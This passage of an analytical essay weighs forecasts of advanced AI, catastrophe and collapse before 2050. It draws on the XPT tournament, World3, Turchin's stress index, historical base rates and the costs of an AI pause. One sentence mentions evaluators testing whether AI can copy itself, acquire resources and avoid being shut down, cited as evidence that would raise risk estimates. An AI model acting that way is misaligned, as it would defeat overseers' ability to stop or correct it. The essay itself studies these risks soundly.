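| Metaculus (July 2026) | A publicly announced general AI system | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI that can take over AI research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

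Different milestones probably explain much of the spread in forecasts, but political assumptions can also produce a large gap, even when forecasters define advanced AI the same way. In the invented example, a 10% yearly chance of advanced AI gives a median of 2033 if nobody slows down. Adding a 20% chance of an agreement to slow down that never lapses moves the median to 2036, and a 50% chance moves it to 2048.

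### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the decisions it is about. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads.

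Warnings about AI could become inaccurate if governments act on them. Suppose that, in the invented example, the chance of an agreement is half the probability the forecaster publishes. If she publishes 60%, the chance of an agreement is 30%, and the true chance of advanced AI by 2035 falls to 44%. If she then publishes 44%, the chance of an agreement drops to 22%, and the true chance of advanced AI rises to 48%. Only a forecast of 47% remains correct after it is published.

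The process settles on that number because alarm reduces the danger here. Forecasts about cooperation itself can behave differently. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government gets 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it holds back alone. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3q on average and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better when q is above 50%.

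Suppose both governments trust the same forecaster. If she says there is a 90% chance that each will hold back, both do, but if she says 10%, both build. Events seem to confirm either forecast, so a good record would not show whether she had predicted the outcome or caused it. This is a reason to be careful with confident statements that rivals will never cooperate on AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a statement would make no difference, because both sides would build anyway.

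Millions of people read *AI 2027*, and US Vice President JD Vance mentioned it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China. A politician might conclude from it that a race would be disastrous, or that China is too close behind for the United States to slow down. There is no good way to measure which message has had more influence.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues clearly hope to change the future they describe, and in their November update they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments paused AI development in early 2027 and the predicted AI never appeared, critics could call the forecast a false alarm, and the forecasters could answer that they had assumed no slowdown. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody would know what would have happened without the pause. Forecasters can make their forecasts a little easier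 to judge later by publishing how likely they think a slowdown is, along with separate forecasts with and without one.

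## What forecasters say about catastrophe before 2050

Many forecasts of advanced AI assume that no major war or disaster will interrupt its development, and the five powers' pact can last only if all five states survive. The chance of a global catastrophe before the end of 2050 therefore matters to both. The most systematic early attempt to estimate it was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

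### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others on catastrophic risk in general. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Each person first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups. Next, the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, they showed each merged group what the others had predicted and why. Participants could revise their forecasts as they went, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

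For the main questions, participants gave probabilities for outcomes by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts. They also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

### The medians for 2050

The table shows each group's median at the end of the tournament. The AI figures and the superforecasters' total come from a post that the institute wrote with the researcher Rose Hadshar. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures come from Clancy.

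| Event by the end of 2050 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.73% | 5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% | 1.83% | 3.4% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| A natural pathogen kills over 1% | 1.69% | 5% |
| Any cause kills over 10% | 3.85% | About 8%, estimated from 20% by 2100 |

The experts' total of 20% by 2100 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If the risk is the same every year, that implies about 8% by 2050. The same method turns the superforecasters' 9.05% by 2100 into 3.4% by 2050. They actually gave 3.85%, so the experts' 8% may be slightly low too.

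The pathogen rows use a threshold of 1% of humanity killed because the organisers feared that a written debate about killing 10% could give someone dangerous ideas. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers asked about 10% only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion. In the second survey, superforecasters put the chance of a pathogen killing that many people by 2100 at 0.8% for an engineered pathogen and 1% for a natural one. Biology experts said 3% and 0.85%, but only seven of them answered.

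The forecasts date from October 2022, and four of the 28 years they cover have passed without a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 0.85% chance of one by 2030, or about 0.1% a year. Subtracting the risk for the past four years from their forecast leaves about 3.4% for the 24 years to the end of 2050, an average of about 0.15% a year. If every catastrophe ended the pact, the risk of catastrophe would use up about two-fifths of the pact's 0.35% yearly limit by the superforecasters' estimate and about four-fifths by the experts', even if nobody cheated.

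Both groups spread the risk of nuclear catastrophe fairly evenly over the years to 2050, but they expected the AI risk to come later. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050.

### Why deaths don't measure collapse

The tournament's main questions cover only catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity within five years, so they could leave out a collapse that kills fewer people or unfolds more slowly. Even the Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the world's population in six years, would not have counted.

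The extinction questions would exclude even more collapses, since they require the population to fall below 5,000. Superforecasters gave a 0.3% chance of that by 2050 from all causes, about a thirteenth of the chance they gave for a catastrophe. A collapse could count as a catastrophe but not an extinction, or as neither.

Estimating the probability of collapse from these forecasts also requires estimates of how often a catastrophe leads to collapse and how likely collapse is without one. If a tenth of catastrophes lead to collapse and the chance of collapse without a catastrophe is 0.5%, the superforecasters' 3.85% implies about a 0.9% chance of collapse by 2050. If nine-tenths lead to collapse and the chance without a catastrophe is 3%, the result is about 6.5%. The chance of collapse could therefore be lower or higher than the tournament's total.

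A yes-or-no question also treats 11% of humanity dying the same as 90%. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) argues that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods statisticians use to assess extreme events. In the pathogen forecasts, the less likely event accounts for more expected deaths. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.8% chance that one would kill over 10%. At today's population, a 4% chance of 80 million deaths means 3.2 million expected deaths, while a 0.8% chance of 800 million means 6.4 million. The forecasts don't show how far above 10% the death toll might go.

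### Which numbers fit together

The superforecasters' figures add up reasonably well. AI and nuclear weapons account for about 2.6 percentage points of their 3.85% total. If their 1.8% pathogen risk by 2100 is spread evenly over time, about 0.65 points of it fall before 2050. That leaves about 0.6 points for everything else, such as a very large conventional war. This is only a rough check, because medians of separate questions don't have to add up exactly.

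Metaculus forecasts of global catastrophe tend to fall between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. Hadshar cites a Metaculus forecast of a 3.99% chance that an AI failure kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% and its AI experts 12%. Those two groups placed between a third and a little over two-fifths of their AI risk before 2050. If the same is true of the Metaculus forecast, the risk by 2050 is about 1.5%. For a pathogen killing over 95% of humanity by 2100, Metaculus forecasters gave 0.17%. For extinction from a pathogen, a slightly stricter outcome, the tournament's superforecasters gave 0.012% and its biology experts 1.01%.

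The experts' biological forecasts are harder to reconcile. Their median chance of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity by 2050 was 8%. But when asked how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by then, they gave a median answer of zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of another cause, such as an AI releasing the pathogen. They may also have been thinking of laboratory accidents, and few experts answered some of these questions. Superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks, which is consistent with the 1.5% chance they gave of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity.

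Like Toby Ord's estimate, all these figures already take into account whatever cooperation the forecasters expected, so they reveal little about how much an agreement would help. Some teams argued that regulation would keep AI under control, others that collective action problems would leave safety research underfunded. Williams recommends asking forecasters for separate estimates under different policies.

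### Estimating what has never happened

Forecasters usually begin with how often something has happened before. A nuclear catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, has never happened. Some participants used the "rule of three", under which the yearly risk of something that hasn't happened in n years is probably no more than 3/n. After 77 years without one, the upper limit is 3.9% a year, or about a two-in-three chance over 28 years. The historical record is therefore compatible with a far higher risk than either group forecast.

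Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses, or added up Cold War false alarms and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. One team noted that the starting point could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Participants also disagreed about whether smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this disagreement may explain why superforecasters and nuclear experts were much further apart on extinction than on catastrophe.

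For natural pathogens, teams most often put the past rate of epidemics killing over 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would give about an 8–9% chance of one by 2050. The experts (5%) and the superforecasters (1.69%) both gave lower chances, mainly because they expected vaccines and better medicine to help.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the evidence does. In a parallel survey of the public, people who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed this out and asked whether the experts' high estimates of AI risk had the same cause. Someone used to percentages may choose 1% to mean "very unlikely", though 1% is one in a hundred.

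When asked for percentages, the median respondent among the public gave a 1% chance of nuclear extinction by 2030 and the same 1% by 2050, although the second period is twenty years longer. An institute employee, speaking personally, replied to a reader that the effect of the question format was probably weaker in the tournament, because most experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the reader answered that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. Another commenter suspected that examples of very rare events, rather than the odds format, had lowered the answers.

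The problem is probably worst for extinction, where superforecasters had to choose between figures such as 0.03% and 0.003%. People deal more often with probabilities around 5%, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe, although that question is just as unfamiliar.

### Nobody collects a prize after the end of the world

Prizes normally encourage honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes a catastrophe has probability p and reports r. She receives 1 − r² if it doesn't happen and 1 − (1 − r)² if it does. Her expected prize is

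(1 − p)(1 − r²) + p(1 − (1 − r)²),

which is highest when r = p. But if the catastrophe would kill her or the organisers, she can collect only the first part, which is highest when r = 0. Someone who sincerely believed in a 5% risk would then do best by reporting none.

Most people would survive a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, so the distortion is smaller there. A forecaster who puts the risk at 5%, but thinks she would have only a 50% chance of collecting her reward if it happened, would do best to report about 2.6%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to extreme risks because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find.

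Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the XPT avoided most of this problem by paying instead for things such as arguments, forecasts of smaller events and reciprocal scoring. But reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, even if the others are wrong. The participants who were best at it also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.5%, compared with 5% for all AI experts.

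That would be good evidence for the lower figures if skill at predicting opinions carried over to predicting distant events, but Hadshar notes that nobody has established this. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

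### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three others about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

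Someone who had trusted the two groups equally could use the Olympiad result to judge between them. The result was about 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the other group's, so her confidence in the experts' view of AI progress should rise from 50% to about 79%. The other three results also favor the experts, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

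Forecasters also overestimated some kinds of progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was, and the experts expected machines to capture sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually captured. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer the group figures in the table to any one person's guess.

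The institute found almost no relationship between participants' short-range accuracy and their views about the risks by 2100, so it couldn't use that accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. Most earlier evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolved within two years, so it doesn't show whether to trust their long-range forecasts either.

Faster AI progress does matter for the 2050 estimates, though, because forecasters stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If the same multipliers applied to an AI catastrophe by 2050, the superforecasters' 0.73% would become about 3%, and the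 experts' 5% would become 15%. This adjustment is rough, since the survey asked about a different outcome and date. But by the superforecasters' own reasoning, someone who now expects artificial general intelligence around 2030 has good reason to think 0.73% is too low.

A policy decision can also depend on which group's forecasts are used. Clancy used the tournament to ask whether speeding up science is worth the added danger from engineered viruses. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied 140 times as much yearly extinction risk as the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make faster science a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than a century of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for faster science to be a mistake.

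### Why debate changed so few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months, despite prizes for good arguments. Participants partly blamed the format. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then. He worked with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and never felt any connection to them. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

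The groups also differed before they began forecasting. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers recruited partly from groups that work on existential risk, so the experts were more likely to include people who already took the danger seriously.

Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later study with more thorough discussion in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The 22 participants included a worried group who put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and a sceptical group who put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

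The study also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. Still, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if independent evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group would change its estimate substantially depending on whether major powers went to war.

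Karger thinks the groups disagree partly about how fragile the world is. In the original tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Technical views about AI alone can't easily explain that pattern. Someone who generally expects governments to respond well to danger will give lower estimates for all three.

They disagree less about AI's long-term future. Both groups in the later study gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. That question included some disasters short of extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about whether the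 danger comes this century or later, which strongly affects a forecast for 2050.

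## What models and historical base rates say about collapse before 2050

The tournament's forecasters relied on judgement, but other researchers have modelled how a collapse could happen or studied how earlier societies ended. Some of these methods make collapse look almost certain and others very unlikely, largely because of choices the researchers made before looking at any data.

### Growing too fast to stop in time

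The best-known model of collapse is World3. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, business people and officials, and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. The model does not divide the world into countries. It tracks population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Two loops drive growth: more people have more children, and more factories make more goods, some of which are used to build new factories.

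Growth would do little harm if it slowed as it approached a limit, but World3 includes long delays. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age. Some pollutants take twenty years to cause visible illness. Population can keep growing for seventy years after couples start averaging fewer than two children.

A delay does more harm when growth is faster. Suppose people notice a pollutant's effects twenty years after it passes a safe level. If pollution grows 1% a year, it will be 22% above that level by then, and at 3% a year it will be 82% above. The MIT team compared this to driving blindfolded while a passenger gives directions, which is safe only if the driver goes very slowly.

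In the "standard run", which continues past trends without new policies, growth turns into decline in four steps:

1. Industry grows until resources become scarce and harder to extract.
2. Extraction then needs more and more of the world's capital.
3. Too little capital is left to replace worn-out factories or supply farms and health services, so industrial output and food production fall.
4. The death rate rises and population declines.

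Overshoot can also damage land and other resources, so the decline may go below a level that the world could once have supported.

Finding more resources helps surprisingly little while growth is exponential. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it will last

ln(1 + rS)/r years.

A resource stock that would last 400 years at the current rate of use lasts about 85 years if use grows 3% a year. Doubling the stock adds only about 22 years. When the MIT team doubled the resources in its World3 model, industry kept growing until pollution, rather than resource depletion, caused the collapse. *The Limits to Growth* also reports a run in which population stays constant after 1975, but industry keeps growing and collapses when resources run out.

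### Fifty years of data

Researchers usually test World3 by comparing four of its scenarios with what has happened since. The last column of the table shows for how many of ten variables each scenario was the closest match in *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021). The counts add up to more than ten because scenarios often tied.

| Scenario | What it assumes | What follows | Best matches |
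|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Resource shortages cause a collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual with double resources | Twice the resources | Pollution causes a collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Technology becomes too costly and output declines moderately | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

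The stabilised world would require people in every country to limit industry for decades, which would take far more coordination than a pact among five powers.

Graham Turner made several comparisons between 2008 and 2014 and found that business as usual fit best, though he did not test the version with double resources. The double-resources and comprehensive-technology scenarios fit best by Herrington's counts. In both, growth in food, industry and welfare stops within about a decade of 2020, but only the double-resources scenario ends in collapse.

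In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust 21 of the model's settings to fit the data better, which reduced the overall error by 18%. In their version, industrial output peaks about now, and a collapse caused by resource depletion begins between 2024 and 2030. The three researchers or teams had broadly similar data but disagreed about which scenario fits best, and therefore about what would end growth.

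Earlier versions of the model put some turning points at dates that have already passed. According to EncycloReader, industrial output and food per person peak in 2015 in the 1972 standard run, and population peaks at seven billion in 2030. The actual population passed eight billion in 2022. *Lethal Model 2*, a 1992 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, describes the baseline of an updated version, in which food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next thirty years. Food supply per person actually rose over that period.

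The modellers have always said that their scenarios are not exact predictions. One wrong date is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the whole model, but the model also cannot be used to show that a collapse will begin by 2030.

### Prices and substitutes

Economists objected from the start that World3 has no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and develop substitutes. In the example above, suppose the economy grows 3% a year but needs 4% less of the resource each year for the same output. Total use then falls by about 1% a year. Even if this continued forever, the total used would equal only about 100 years of use at today's rate, and three-quarters of the stock would stay in the ground.

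The dispute depends on how easily labour, machines and land can replace natural resources, as Nordhaus's own growth model shows. Natural resources received about a tenth of the world's income at the time, so in his model a 1% cut in resource use lowers output by about 0.1%. If replacing resources stays equally easy as their use falls, halving resource use lowers output by only about 7%, which technical progress of 1% a year would make up for in seven years. But if the other inputs are poor substitutes, each further 1% cut lowers output by more than the last. In the extreme case, where nothing can replace resources, halving their use would halve output.

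The modellers reply that they have tested optimistic assumptions about technology. In the comprehensive technology scenario, technology improves by 4% a year, and output still declines eventually. This reply is only partly convincing, because the modellers also decide how expensive the technology becomes. Herrington adds that prices often leave out pollution damage and that governments subsidise fossil fuels heavily.

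The two sides disagree less about pollution than their quarrel suggests. Nordhaus accepts that markets don't automatically solve environmental problems. He thinks growth might run into a "political limit", where societies could prevent the damage at modest cost but lack the will or skill. A lack of cooperation would then limit growth while resources were still plentiful.

### Why a good fit gives no probability

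Suppose someone thinks the world has a 20% chance of heading for the double-resources collapse and an 80% chance of heading for the softer decline in the technology scenario. If both scenarios match the past fifty years equally well, she has no reason to change those odds based on the data. The real situation is close to this, since Herrington notes that the two scenarios hardly differ before 2020 and that a few more years of data could change which one fits best.

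A flexible model can also fit the data for the wrong reasons. The recalibrated version sets the share of working-age people in the labour force at 102%. That is impossible, so the setting is probably compensating for an error elsewhere in the model.

The quantities that determine how growth ends in World3 are the hardest to measure. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, say researchers can't easily check the model's figures for non-renewable resources and persistent pollution against available data. Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption as a proxy for all resources and carbon dioxide as a proxy for all pollution. They also think the model stops being useful once its curves turn down, because people and institutions would then behave differently. World3 can therefore illustrate how growth might stop, but it can't show whether the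 decline would become a collapse.

The modellers reported in 1992 that overshoot and collapse was by far the most common result in thousands of runs. How often collapse occurred in those runs isn't its probability, because the modellers chose which runs to try. Turning the runs into a forecast would require estimating how likely each set of assumptions is, including the policies people might adopt.

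### Political stress and the unrest of the 2010s

World3 leaves out politics, which is central to structural-demographic theory. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed the theory to explain revolutions, and Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, developed it further. In this theory, political crises are like earthquakes. The trigger, such as a police killing or a disputed election, is almost impossible to predict, but the pressure builds slowly enough to measure.

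Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, calculate a political stress index by multiplying three components:

| Component | Formula | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| Popular distress | (1/w) × u × a | w: typical wage divided by GDP per person; u: share of people living in cities; a: share aged 20 to 29 |
| Competition within the elite | e/(ε × s) | e: elite share of the population; ε: average elite income divided by GDP per person; s: government jobs per person |
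| Weakness of the state | d × (1 − T) | d: national debt divided by GDP; T: share of people who trust the government |

The theory connects the first two components. When wages lag behind the economy, the elite keeps more of what the country produces, which attracts more people into the elite. Eventually too many of them compete for the same incomes and government posts. If λ is the share of the population that works, average elite income is

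ε = (1 − λw)/e.

Suppose half the population works, the average wage (w) falls from 1.2 times GDP per person to 1, and the elite grows from 2% to 4% of the population. The elite's average income then drops from 20 times GDP per person to 12.5 times. Competition within the elite rises 3.2-fold, and lower wages raise popular distress by a fifth. If state weakness also triples, the whole index rises more than elevenfold.

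In 2010 Turchin predicted that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the next decade, even though riots and protests had been declining for decades. When he and Andrey Korotayev checked the data up to 2018, they found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had both increased about tenfold in the United States, with a similar pattern in Britain. They concluded that the forecast was accurate.

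Turchin correctly predicted a change of direction, but this supports his theory less than it seems to. He and a colleague judged his own forecast, and "growing instability" could describe many different outcomes. Unrest also rose at about the same time in France, Italy and Spain, for which they had no complete model. A shared cause, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, might explain much of the increase everywhere, and the index leaves out influences from abroad. If, for example, unrest had a 90% chance of rising if the theory was right and a 50% chance if it was wrong, someone who started out 50% confident in the theory should become 64% confident after seeing unrest rise.

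Even a perfect forecast of unrest would be of little use in predicting global collapse. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots. The crises that the theory's supporters have studied include the European revolutions of 1848, which overthrew or frightened several governments without destroying the societies they ruled. Turchin and Korotayev report that periods of heightened instability typically last 10–15 years. They model one country at a time, so their index doesn't measure how trouble in several countries could combine. Unrest threatens the five powers' pact more directly, because it could bring to power a government that rejects it.

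### A model in which forests decide everything

The most alarming estimate comes from Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, who give humanity less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, even on their most optimistic assumptions. They adapted a model of Easter Island to the whole planet. N is the number of people and R is the area of forest:

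dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R₀) − aNR

In the first equation, each square kilometre of forest supports β people, and the population grows by up to r = 1% a year until it reaches that limit. In the second, forest regrows towards its original area R₀ by at most r′ = 0.1% a year, while each person clears it at a constant rate a. The model has no farms, so losing half the forest halves the number of people the Earth can support.

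The result depends heavily on β. Bologna and Aquino prefer a value of 170, which they get by dividing an estimated maximum population of 10 billion by the original 60 million square kilometres of forest. About 40 million remain, enough for 6.8 billion people in the model. Starting from 2000, the population then peaks after 22 years, at what they call the "no-return point". Their equations and figures put that peak at about 6.1 billion people, but the actual population reached eight billion in 2022 and was still growing.

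They also try β = 700, which is closer to what actual population growth implies. This moves the point of no return to 130 years after the start, or about 2130. Their warning that only a few decades remain therefore depends on the earlier value of β, which has already proved wrong.

The 10% comes from a second assumption in the model, that humanity can avoid collapse only by learning to capture nearly all the energy the Sun gives off, for instance with a "Dyson sphere" of collectors around it. That is about 40 trillion times as much energy as people use today. Bologna and Aquino assume that energy use doubles every two years except during economic slumps, a rate taken from the historical improvement of computer chips. Even then, reaching that level takes about 180 years on average. At 2% growth a year, which is closer to the actual rate, it would take nearly 1,600 years.

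So the model estimates the chance of building a Dyson sphere before deforestation stops population growth. It leaves out the possibility that people avoid collapse by planting trees, improving farms or having fewer children. Bologna and Aquino admit that constant rates are a rough approximation, but they find it hard to imagine large changes within a few decades without very strong collective efforts. The model assumes that people don't make such efforts, but anyone estimating the risk needs to know whether they can.

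### Past societies and the only global one

Luke Kemp, who compiled the dataset of state lifespans discussed earlier, describes many historical collapses in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). His "Goliaths" are societies in which a few people dominate the rest. They tend to arise where rulers can seize stored food such as grain, control the best weapons and prevent people from leaving. As the elite takes more, inequality grows and the society becomes fragile, until it falls to a drought, invasion or epidemic that it might once have survived.

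Kemp argues that collapse was not always bad for ordinary people, some of whom were healthier after the Roman Empire stopped taxing them. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse because most people can no longer feed themselves without trade, several governments have nuclear weapons, and a failure in one region could spread to the others.

These differences also make it hard to use past societies to estimate the risk today. A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. But today's global civilisation is the first of its kind, so the cases in any reference class will differ from it in some important way.

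One approach is to treat global civilisation as an average empire, which Ciliberti found lasted 298 years. This gives it about an 8% chance of ending within 24 years. But many of the empires' endings were only changes of rulers. If a quarter were real collapses, the chance of collapse falls to about 2%.

The result also depends on how closely the parts of the world are connected. Suppose the world has five blocs, each with an 8% chance of collapsing by 2050, and global collapse means at least three of them fall. If they fail independently, the chance of global collapse is only about 0.45%. If one bloc's collapse would always bring down the others, the chance is at least 8%, and it could be much higher if each bloc has its own ways of failing. The closest historical parallel may be the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE, where the Hittite Empire and the Mycenaean palaces fell within a few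 decades of each other, but that is one case in a single region.

Another approach uses only the fact that global civilisation has survived so far. If it has lasted T years, and every constant hazard rate seemed equally likely beforehand, its chance of ending within the next t years is

t/(T + t).

The answer then depends on when global civilisation began:

| Reference class | Chance of ending by 2050 |
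|---|---|
| Average empire | 8% |
| Average empire, if a quarter of endings were collapses | 2% |
| Five independent blocs, of which three must fall | 0.4% |
| Global civilisation since 1500, when regular ocean voyages began to link the continents | 4% |
| Global civilisation since 1870, with steamships and telegraphs | 13% |
| Global civilisation since 1945, with nuclear weapons | 23% |
| Humanity over 300,000 years | 0.008% |

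The last row is useful mainly for natural dangers such as asteroid impacts, which threatened people in the Stone Age as much as they do now. It is almost no help in estimating the risk of nuclear war or engineered viruses. The 1945 date includes those dangers, but leaves so few years of evidence that the 23% comes mostly from the formula's starting assumption.

Any choice among these rows is a judgment, and averaging them would only hide that. The tournament's forecasts of catastrophe fall within this range, but so would almost any moderate estimate. Base rates are therefore enough to make a forecast of near-certain collapse look extreme, but too weak as evidence to show whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%.

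The table compares what each method can offer someone who wants an estimate for 2050:

| Method | What it calls collapse | What it implies for 2050 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| World3 | Steep falls in industrial output, food and population | Growth stops by about 2030 in three of the four scenarios, with no probability attached | Different scenarios fit the past about equally well |
| Structural-demographic theory | Violent unrest or the breakdown of one state | No estimate of global collapse | Few tests on future events |
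| Bologna and Aquino | Rapid population decline after forest loss | A no-return point in 2022 or about 2130 | No escape except through a huge leap in energy use |
| Kemp's history of collapse | The break-up of a society's government, economy and population together | A warning without a date | Earlier societies were regional and had no nuclear weapons |
| Lifespans of empires | The end of an empire or dynasty | 0.4% to 8% in the examples above | Many endings were not collapses |
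| Survival of global civilisation so far | A global breakdown, which has never happened | 4% to 23%, depending on the starting date | Only one case |

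## How an AI pause and the risk of collapse affect each other

A long pause would give people more time to make advanced AI safe, but a war or a pandemic could wreck civilisation during it. So whether the five powers' pact would make the world safer depends on the risk of collapse as well as the risk from AI.

### Risks of waiting and risks of arriving

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, such as a world with superintelligence. According to the wiki entry *State vs. step risk*, the size of a step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes, so it gives no default reason for or against delay.

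Waiting lowers a step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he puts the state risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at only 0.003% a year. If those were the only other dangers, delay would clearly be worthwhile.

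McAleese treats engineered pandemics and other new technologies as step risks, which together come to about 8% a century. Spread evenly, that is more than 0.08% a year, over 25 times his state risk though still far below one percentage point. But all these figures cover only existential catastrophes, not collapses from which people eventually recover, so the yearly risk of collapse could be much higher.

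### What ten years of waiting costs

Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that collapse and AI catastrophe are equally bad, and that safe AI would end the risk of collapse. If λ is the yearly risk of collapse during the pause, the chance of avoiding both disasters is

exp(−10λ) × 0.95.

Without a pause, it is 90%. All these figures are illustrative.

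| Risk of collapse per year | Chance of collapse in ten years | Chance of avoiding both disasters with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.54% | 5.3% | 90% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 86.0% |

At 0.1% a year the pause is clearly worthwhile, and at 1% it does more harm than good. The break-even point for a pause of T years that lowers AI risk from p to q is

λ = ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]/T,

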